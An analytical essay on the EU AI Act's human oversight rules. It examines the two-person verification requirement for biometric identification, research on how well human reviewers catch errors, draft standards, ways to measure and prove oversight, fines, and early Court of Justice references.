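The Commission's draft guidelines exclude even some searches of large databases from remote identification because the person takes an active part. Identification is not remote when a football club's camera checks each supporter who steps up to the entrance against a list of banned fans, or when police search with a photograph taken of a suspect in custody. Article 14(5) would not require a second check in either case, although a false match could still turn away an innocent supporter or link the suspect to someone else's crime. Recital 73 justifies the two-person rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match, but the Commission's test for remoteness depends on how the system obtains the image.

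### What the two people have to do

At the football club, each reviewer would have to compare the CCTV image with the photograph in the database and conclude that they show the same person. If either disagrees, the club may not act. The rule covers any "action or decision", so a steward may not approach the supporter until both have confirmed the match.

The Act requires the two reviewers to work "separately" but does not define the word. It rules out a joint check, but it is less clear whether one reviewer may see that the other has already confirmed the match. The Council added "separately" to make the provision effective, so the better reading is that the software should hide each reviewer's answer until both have answered.

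Recital 73, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, allows the two people to come from one or more organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. The club could therefore use its own security manager and an employee of its security company. The operator is a convenient but not ideal choice, because they selected the image and may be hoping for a result. Under the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delays, and it could be enough for the system to record the separate verifications automatically in its logs.

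Article 14(5) binds the provider, whose oversight measures must "ensure" that the deployer does not act on a match until two people have confirmed it. The provider could design the software to withhold the supporter's name until both have done so under separate logins. This would not stop a steward who recognises the face on the screen from acting sooner, so the instructions for use also have to tell the club's staff to wait.

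For these systems, Article 12(3) sets out the minimum contents of the logs. In the European Commission's consolidated text, they are:

- the start and end of each use;
- the reference database that the system searched;
- the input data that led to a match;
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

An auditor could learn from these entries that the security manager and the contractor both took part. The entries need not show what each of them answered, how long they looked, or whether one saw the other's answer first. An auditor with only the minimum log could not tell whether the two had confirmed 300 matches in a row without disagreeing. A provider that wants to show that the checks were separate has to record more than Article 12 requires.

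### What the exception leaves

The exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum applies only where EU or national law "considers" the two-person rule disproportionate. Once Article 14 applies, a police force has to use two reviewers unless a law has relieved it of that duty. An internal police instruction would probably not count as "law". A statute that authorises facial recognition without mentioning a second reviewer is a harder case. The word "considers" suggests that the legislature must have weighed the requirement and rejected it, so silence should leave the rule in place, but Article 14(5) does not specify how explicit the law has to be. It also does not limit the exception to urgent cases or require the law to replace the second reviewer with another check.

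Outside those four areas, the rule applies without exception. The Act defines law enforcement as work by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. The exception may therefore cover a contractor that searches a football club's footage for the police, but it does not cover a club that searches its own footage for its own purposes. The rule would also apply to a broadcaster that uses facial recognition to find public figures in its archive.

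Private searches of this kind are probably less common than police searches, since the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. Many of the Commission's examples of remote biometric identification are police work, such as identifying a burglar from CCTV or an offender in images of child abuse. If every member state used the exception fully, the two-person rule would mainly protect people from errors by clubs, shops and broadcasters, whereas if none did, it would also cover most of the searches that can lead to an arrest. National legislatures will therefore determine much of what the rule covers in practice. A provider that sells in several countries would have to build the two-person check anyway, perhaps as a setting that a deployer may switch off only where the law allows it.

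### The separate safeguards for police

Police searches must also follow rules that do not apply to a football club. Article 5 bans the police from using live remote identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing persons and the victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find or identify suspects of serious crimes listed in the Act. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*, a judge or an independent administrative authority should specifically authorise each use, normally beforehand. The police may start without authorisation only if the case is so urgent that they cannot ask first.

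Article 26(10) covers "post-remote" identification, in which police search recorded material. The authorisation they need depends on the question they are trying to answer.

| Police search | Example | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Live search in a public place | Looking for a missing child with the cameras in a railway station | From a judge or independent authority, normally beforehand |
| Targeted search of recordings | Tracing a known suspect's route through a city's CCTV | From a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours |
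| Initial identification | Finding the name of a robber whose face appears on CCTV | None |

If the authority refuses to authorise a targeted search, the police must immediately stop using the system for that search and delete the personal data linked to that use. According to the AI Act Service Desk, the police may never use post-remote identification in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a proceeding, a threat or a missing person. One example in the Commission's draft is running facial recognition on everyone recorded by a city centre's cameras over a weekend. Police must also document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. Member states may adopt stricter laws.

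None of this directly replaces a second reviewer. A judge who authorises a search decides whether it is justified, usually before there is any match to assess. The search that first identifies a potential suspect needs no authorisation, though it can bring an innocent person into an investigation. The wrongful arrest in Detroit that Green describes followed a match from this kind of search. If a national law also removed the second reviewer, one officer could make someone a suspect based on a false match.

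The closest substitute for a second reviewer is the rule in Article 26(10) that the police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the output of a post-remote biometric identification system. Article 5(3) contains a similar ban for live systems. The Commission's draft suggests checking whether the person was somewhere else at the time. This can be more valuable than a second reviewer, because an alibi does not depend on how alike two faces look. The rule covers only decisions with an adverse legal effect. An arrest has one, but it is less clear whether a few minutes of questioning in the street does.

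### How well one person judges a match

People are worse at comparing photographs of strangers than they tend to think. On a standard test with good front-facing photographs, people usually get 15 to 20 per cent of answers wrong, according to *Unfamiliar face recognition*, a review of research on face matching. Practice does not seem to solve the problem. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else.

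*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to the situation in Article 14(5). The researchers used a commercial program to search a database of more than a million Australian passport photographs. For each applicant, participants saw eight of the faces that the program ranked as most similar. Half of the lists included an older photograph of the applicant, and the other half showed only other people. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the right face or answer that it was not there.

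| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who use the software in their work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, yet did no better than people who had never seen one. The officers' accuracy ranged from 20 to 85 per cent and was unrelated to their length of service. A deployer therefore cannot infer from years of service that a reviewer has the "necessary competence". White and colleagues recommend selecting staff by testing them on the task itself.

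The examiners overlooked the right face as often as everyone else, but they were less likely to pick a wrong one, which is the error the two-person rule in Article 14(5) is meant to prevent. With only seven examiners, the size of this advantage is uncertain.

These percentages also count cases in which people overlooked a true match, so they do not show how often people confirm false ones. Half of the lists contained the right person, whereas very few do in passport work. Software has improved since 2015 and probably finds the right person more often today, but that does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier when the right person is missing. White and colleagues concluded that searching a very large database makes the human task harder, because the software finds people who look very much alike.

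Police seem to have the same difficulty. In the London trial that Green cites, officers believed three times as many matches as were correct, so at least two-thirds of the matches they believed must have been wrong. The share of false matches that the officers confirmed is a different figure, which depends on how many false matches the software showed them.

### What two reviewers could achieve

Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and a single reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of them, which is a little better than the passport officers did with live faces. If a second reviewer has the same error rate and the two make unrelated mistakes, both will wrongly confirm 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, of the false matches. The number that pass falls from 100 to 10.

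That result depends on the reviewers' errors being unrelated. The table shows what happens when they are not.

| Assumption | False matches confirmed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 100 |
| Two reviewers with unrelated errors | 10 |
| Two reviewers who find the same faces difficult | About 33 |
| Two reviewers who each relax and confirm 20 per cent | 40 |
| One reviewer sees the other's mistaken approval and accepts half of them | 50 |
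| One reviewer always follows the other | 100 |

The row on difficult faces assumes that 100 of the false matches are close lookalikes, and that each reviewer wrongly confirms 55 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the other 900. Each reviewer still confirms 100 false matches in total. But both are likely to confirm the same lookalikes, so more than three times as many errors pass as the simple calculation predicts, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Having reviewers check matches "separately", as Article 14(5) requires, can prevent copying but doesn't make lookalikes easier to recognise.

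Two reviewers of the same ethnicity might also make the same mistakes, since earlier studies found that people are worse at matching faces of a different ethnicity from their own. However, the 2015 passport study unexpectedly found higher accuracy for non-white faces, possibly because the database contained fewer of them and so offered fewer close lookalikes. According to *Recital 32*, technical inaccuracies in biometric identification systems can also lead to biased results and have discriminatory effects.

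Even so, two reviewers would have to become very careless before they jointly confirmed more false matches than one careful reviewer. If their errors were independent, each would have to confirm about 32 per cent of false matches, more than three times the single reviewer's rate.

Requiring a second reviewer to agree also means that more true matches are lost. Suppose each reviewer independently and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true matches. One reviewer would lose 100 out of 1,000 true matches, while two would lose 190. For the football club, this means that some banned supporters escape notice. Police looking for a missing child could fail to follow up a genuine sighting.

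Averaging judgements avoids this drawback. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that averaging the answers of groups of people gave near-perfect accuracy, and that combining one examiner's answers with those of the leading algorithm gave perfect accuracy on that test. When people and software make different mistakes, averaging can cancel some of them out. Under Article 14(5), by contrast, a very confident reviewer cannot outweigh a doubtful one. In a real search, the software has also already proposed the face, which may influence the reviewers before they form their own opinions.

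### Whether pairs check as carefully as individuals

In engineering, duplicating a component makes a system much more reliable if the two components fail independently. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) points out that people do not fail independently. Someone who knows that a colleague is doing the same check may put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

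The experiment had 36 participants work in a simulated chemical plant. Software diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers 144 times, and participants could check each diagnosis against the raw data. Some participants worked alone. Others learned that a partner at the next desk was responsible for the same checks, and that only the team's performance would count. Movable walls separated the desks, and the partners were not allowed to talk.

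People working alone fully checked 112.3 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner each checked 84.6. Together, two partners covered 125.0, which was not significantly more than one person alone. They would have covered about 137 if they had worked independently and as hard as people working alone, so reduced effort removed about half of the expected gain. Most of the remaining advantage came early in the 48-minute session, after which people working alone improved and partners did not. The software never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how often people checked, not how many errors they caught.

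*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people who worked with a partner found 25 per cent fewer software failures than people working alone. Even the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, those with a partner checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

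In an older flight simulation, described in Skitka's NASA report *Automation*, 48 pairs of students were no better at catching a computer aid's errors than 48 students working alone. The aid told them what to do, but it gave six wrong instructions and failed to report six events. The participants knew that their other instruments were always right. On average, they still followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions and overlooked 1.85 of the six unreported events. However, one member of each pair flew and pressed all the buttons while the other helped to monitor and also solved multiplication problems, so the two did not check separately.

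Reminding participants to check the instructions made no significant difference either, whether they saw the word "Verify" with every instruction or learned during training that they must check each one. Only explaining the tendency to over-rely on such aids helped significantly. Participants who received this explanation followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This is some evidence that awareness of automation bias reduces it, though these participants still followed more than four in ten of the wrong instructions.

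None of these experiments involved face matching, and most participants were students, so they cannot show how many false matches two trained reviewers would confirm. They do suggest that the software should hide each reviewer's answer from the other, and that reviewers should know someone will assess them individually. The names in the Article 12 log make this assessment possible, but someone still has to carry it out. The football club could insert test cases with known answers among the real ones and tell each reviewer how they did. White and colleagues suggest something similar for measuring errors in passport offices.

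More reviewers are not necessarily better. Article 14(5) requires "at least two" reviewers, so a cautious deployer might appoint four. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation that assumes each additional person makes the others about 15 per cent less reliable. Under that assumption, teams of two or three are more reliable than one person, but larger teams become less reliable.

### Whether the exception is justified

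Speed is the most obvious argument for the exception. If railway station cameras appear to show a man the police suspect of planning an attack that day, he may leave while an officer waits for a colleague's opinion. A small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. A second reviewer would also reject some true matches, which matters most when a life is at risk. And the police already need authorisation for many searches and must look for other evidence before taking a decision against someone.

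These arguments support a narrower exception than the one in the Act. The two people need not be in the same place or work for the same organisation, so an officer in a control room could check the match for the border post. If each check takes a minute, a second look at 1,000 matches takes less than 17 hours of staff time, which is little compared with the harm of a few wrongful arrests. Speed matters in a live search, but police who compare a robber's face with a database two days after the crime can usually wait for a colleague.

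The experiments do not make a strong case for the exception either. Pairs often do no better than individuals, which could be a reason to let the police do without a second reviewer. But pairs in the 2018 study did have an advantage when each person expected individual feedback, which a police force can arrange.

The main argument against the exception is that it removes the check where a mistake does the most damage. Someone falsely matched at the football club may lose a season ticket, but in a police search they may lose their liberty. The exception is therefore hard to reconcile with recital 73's reason for the rule.

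The law could accommodate both sides by setting different rules for different searches. Where waiting would endanger a life, an officer could act on one person's confirmation, with the second check required immediately afterwards. In the search for a missing child, police could follow up any face that either reviewer considers a match, because speaking to the wrong family does limited harm. The two-person rule could still apply in full to initial identification from recorded footage, which is rarely as urgent and needs no authorisation.

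Migration and asylum authorities have a weaker claim to the exception than the police. Article 26(10) restricts decisions by law enforcement authorities, so if a national law exempted an asylum office from the two-person rule, that article would not by its terms stop the office from relying on a match alone. The general duties in Articles 14 and 26 and data protection law would still apply. An asylum office usually has weeks to decide a claim, and a false match with someone registered in another country under a different name could destroy the applicant's credibility. A legislature would therefore struggle to show that a second check of the photographs is disproportionate in asylum cases.

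## How compliance could be proved and who decides

A provider must show that its oversight measures, such as a two-person check, meet Article 14. For most Annex III systems, the provider itself is the first to judge whether they do.

### The provider's own assessment

The benefits firm assesses its own tool, signs the declaration of conformity and keeps the evidence in its technical documentation, which nobody outside the firm has to read before the sale. Article 16 requires the firm to demonstrate conformity if a national authority makes a reasoned request. An authority that doubts whether caseworkers can catch the tool's errors can therefore start by asking the firm for its evidence.

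Article 43 sets a stricter rule for biometric systems. A provider of facial recognition software may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, that cover the requirements. Otherwise, a notified body has to examine the system. Until a standard covers human oversight, the firm that supplies the football club will probably need a notified body.

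According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines do not let manufacturers take regulated products out of the high-risk class by following harmonised standards and assessing the products themselves. Some manufacturers had hoped to do this.

The Commission cited the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, in autumn 2026, in an announcement that Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates to 19 October. The standard covers quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The presumption does not extend to Article 14. A firm with orderly design procedures can still produce screens that caseworkers misread.

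### The draft standard on human oversight

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Older commentary often calls it prEN 18229-1 because, according to the Serbian standards body ISS, the standards bodies first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight moved to Part 3, which ISS still listed in March 2026 as covering transparency too.

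The public enquiry on Part 3 closed in Germany on 7 October 2026, and no final version appears to have been published by the start of December. DIN sells the draft from €105.20, but its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) publicly lists the draft's contents. Several headings correspond to questions that Article 14 leaves open.

| Heading in the draft | Question it bears on |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | How quickly must an overseer be able to act? |
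| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | How can people oversee a system that acts faster than they can? |
| Limitations on residual risk | How far may a provider count on its customers' checks? |
| Testing for automation bias | Is it enough to tell overseers about the bias? |
| Safe state transition | What must a stop procedure achieve? |
| Manual reviewer independence mechanisms | What does "separately" require of two reviewers? |

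The draft also sorts oversight measures into reviewing results afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. An annex lists the parts of the Act the standard aims to cover, and a provider could expect a presumption of conformity only for those parts.

The answers are not clear from the headings. The clause on testing for automation bias is the most relevant to whether providers must show that oversight works, but it shares a single page with four other headings, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed test procedure. According to BSI, the draft contains both requirements and guidance. If the clause on testing is only guidance, a provider could follow the standard without running any test.

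In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the AI standards (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). They expected to open the enquiry on EN 18286 within weeks, and the Commission cited that standard about a year later. At the same pace, the human oversight standard would arrive around August 2027, four months before Article 14 applies to Annex III systems. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on one earlier standard, but providers will probably have to design their oversight measures before they know the final text.

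Private standards bodies would then have settled questions that the legislators left open. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Court of Justice would still make the final decision on how to interpret them, since it held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that it can interpret harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

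Other guidance is less directly useful to a provider. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, whose German enquiry ended in February 2026. Following the standard would not create a presumption of conformity unless the Commission cited a European version. By July 2026, the Commission had issued draft guidelines on classification and final ones on transparency, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Neither covers how to prove that oversight is effective, which belongs in the guidelines the Commission must issue on Articles 8 to 15.

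### Checklists and trials

Someone has to decide what counts as proof of compliance, with or without a standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, by Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, compares having auditors use a checklist with having researchers test whether overseers catch errors.

An auditor can use a checklist to assess compliance with Article 14, confirming, for example, that there is a stop button and that the overseers have received training on the system's limits. This is quick, cheap and familiar from other audits. But the benefits tool could pass every item while caseworkers corrected only five of its 50 errors.

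The list could also grow indefinitely, since an auditor could add items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift and make each one more specific. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often auditors should repeat the assessment, or whether evidence of poor oversight should trigger a new one.

In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining a recommendation. These tests measure what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but they require people who know how to run user studies, and it often takes several studies to reach reliable conclusions. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and the provider may have to repeat the test after a software update or a change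 of staff.

Small trials also leave a lot of uncertainty. Caseworkers in the firm's trial caught 16 of 20 faulty recommendations, or 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 56 and 94 per cent. If they had caught 160 of 200, the range would narrow to between 74 and 85 per cent. At an error rate of 5 per cent, though, caseworkers would have to review 4,000 recommendations to encounter 200 faulty ones, which would take about 267 hours at four minutes each. The firm could shorten the trial by adding old claims with known errors, but caseworkers who encounter a mistake in every fifth file may look harder than they would at work.

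Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using a test where the checklist gives no clear result. For the benefits tool, an auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the override control exists and takes effect before the payment stops, but the firm would need a trial to show that caseworkers notice when they should use the control.

A checklist alone can prove compliance only under the simplest form of the means reading. The more demanding form requires a trial, and the results reading requires both a trial and data from real use.

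Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", since a company can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best available. They also expect the uncertainty to be hardest on small businesses without a compliance department, some of which may give up on using AI.

### Counting catches and false alarms

A trial that counts only the errors people catch can mislead, because someone who rejects every output catches them all. Langer, Baum and Nadine Schlicker therefore applied signal detection theory to human oversight in 2024. Psychologists use the theory to study how well people pick out a signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output.

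Two rates describe the overseer's performance. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer rejects. The table gives invented figures for three councils. Each uses the benefits tool for 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Council A | Council B | Council C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 50 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
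| Right recommendations rejected, out of 950 | 2 | 200 | 10 |
| Hit rate | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 0.2% | 21% | 1% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 47 | 210 | 20 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones, however cautious they are. The formula is *d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For council B, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.21) is about −0.80, so *d′* is about 1.6, compared with zero for someone who guessed.

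Caseworkers at A and B are almost equally able to recognise a wrong recommendation, but they differ in how much doubt they need before they reject a recommendation. If the firm put a warning on every recommendation, it might turn A's results into B's and report that the hit rate had risen from 10 to 80 per cent. But wrong decisions would have more than quadrupled, assuming that every rejected right recommendation leads to a wrong decision. To reach C's results, the firm would have to help caseworkers tell wrong recommendations from right ones, perhaps by showing a family's current income beside the figure the tool used.

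An authority could therefore ask for both rates, measured on the same people and the same cases, which would be more useful than asking how many errors overseers catch. The rates are averages, so they do not show whether the remaining errors fall on one group of families.

### When people disagree about what an error is

All these figures depend on somebody knowing which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which this is unclear. An AI system selects applicants for interview, and its provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system invites three women and four men. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the list fails the provider's threshold.

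One overseer could reasonably object to the list, and another could reasonably accept it because the numbers are so small. If the system had drawn seven names at random, women would have received three or fewer of the places half the time. The most even split of seven places between two groups of ten is four and three, which gives a ratio of 75 per cent, so an overseer who treated every ratio below 80 per cent as an error would have to reject every possible list.

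The same ratio is much more serious among 2,000 applicants. If the system invited 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 draws. Even then, the overseer would have to find out whether relevant differences in experience explained the gap.

The provider's threshold does not bind the overseer either. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the overseer has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead, because Article 14 aims to protect fundamental rights. Courts applying that law have so far relied more on context and their own judgement than on statistics. The provider, deployer and court may therefore disagree about the correct result.

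Such disagreements change the measured hit rate. Suppose a trial contains ten shortlists, of which six are plainly discriminatory and four resemble the one with three women and four men. A recruiter rejects five of the six and accepts the other four. The recruiter caught five of ten errors, or 50 per cent, if the four count as errors, and five of six, or 83 per cent, if they do not. A provider could define an error before the trial and report the contested cases separately. Otherwise, it could choose whichever definition gives the better figure after the trial.

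### Proving a breach afterwards

An authority investigating a wrongful refusal of benefits has to start from the decision and infer how it was made. Courts can in principle establish a state of mind such as awareness of automation bias, as they do with intent in criminal cases. A single mistaken decision proves little, so an authority could re-enact the decision-making in an experiment, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive for most proceedings.

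They also doubt that a standard psychological test will soon fill the gap. The best-known test for unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly people link groups with good or bad qualities, and psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behaviour. Automation bias mainly involves attention, so it would need a different test.

They consider testimony from experts in behavioural psychology the most practical form of evidence for now. An expert would use the technical documentation, the instructions and the logs to review the conditions in which people worked. If the logs show that a caseworker confirmed a refusal every 12 seconds when a proper review takes four minutes, the expert has good evidence that nobody reviewed the files. Slower confirmations are weaker evidence that the caseworker did a review, because a file can stay open on the screen while they do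 something else.

If a firm's tool logs only its own recommendations, an investigator may have little evidence to examine. Time stamps do not show who was at fault. To hold the firm responsible, the authority would want to see its trial results, what it learned from other councils and whether it changed the design. For the council, it would want the shift plans, training records and targets.

If a case reached the Court of Justice, the quality of the experts could matter a great deal, because the Court does little fact-finding of its own and relies heavily on what the parties submit. In earlier cases with much scientific uncertainty, it considered the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions.

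### What a breach could cost

A provider that breaches Article 14 also breaches Article 16(a), which requires it to ensure that its system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 99(4)(a), the provider can then face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Act sets no minimum fine.

For larger companies, the higher of the two figures applies, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies, and the Omnibus extended this rule to small mid-caps. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* describes the rule for breaches of the transparency duties, which carry the same maximum. If the benefits firm is a small company with a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine is €1.2 million rather than €15 million.

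Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is a separate breach, with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU. A firm that reported council B's hit rate but concealed its false alarms might also risk this fine.

### The questions before the Court of Justice

No court appears to have received a question about Article 14. The first references on the AI Act came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria and concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI.

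In C-806/24, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), he argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees was an automated decision under Article 86. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, many of them about consumer contracts. One is whether a judge may review such an automated decision as a human being. Another is whether lawyers or senior judicial officers must be involved when a company uses an automated system in consumer contracts. Both concern human involvement around or after a decision rather than product design, and neither mentions Article 14.

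The same court sent a second reference in the same dispute. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice rejected it as manifestly inadmissible because it did not sufficiently explain why an answer was necessary (*Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). That order does not decide C-806/24, whose outcome does not appear to be public.

A third reference, C-245/25, concerns oversight more directly. It arose from a dispute between two insurers in which an expert had used software to prepare a report. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes the software as simulating a road accident from data the expert entered. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the Bulgarian court asks whether an expert satisfies the "right to human oversight" by reviewing the result and adjusting the software's default settings.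 The Bulgarian court ties that right to Article 86, which does not mention human oversight, so the Court of Justice may never answer the question.

In the commentary *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) considers that neither C-806/24 nor C-245/25 can succeed on Article 86 yet. But the Bulgarian court in C-245/25 has also asked whether it may refer questions about provisions that have entered into force but do not yet apply. If the Court of Justice says yes, a national court could ask before December 2027 what "effectively overseen" means, provided the answer matters to its case. If it says no, the first answer will have to wait for a dispute that arises once Article 14 applies.
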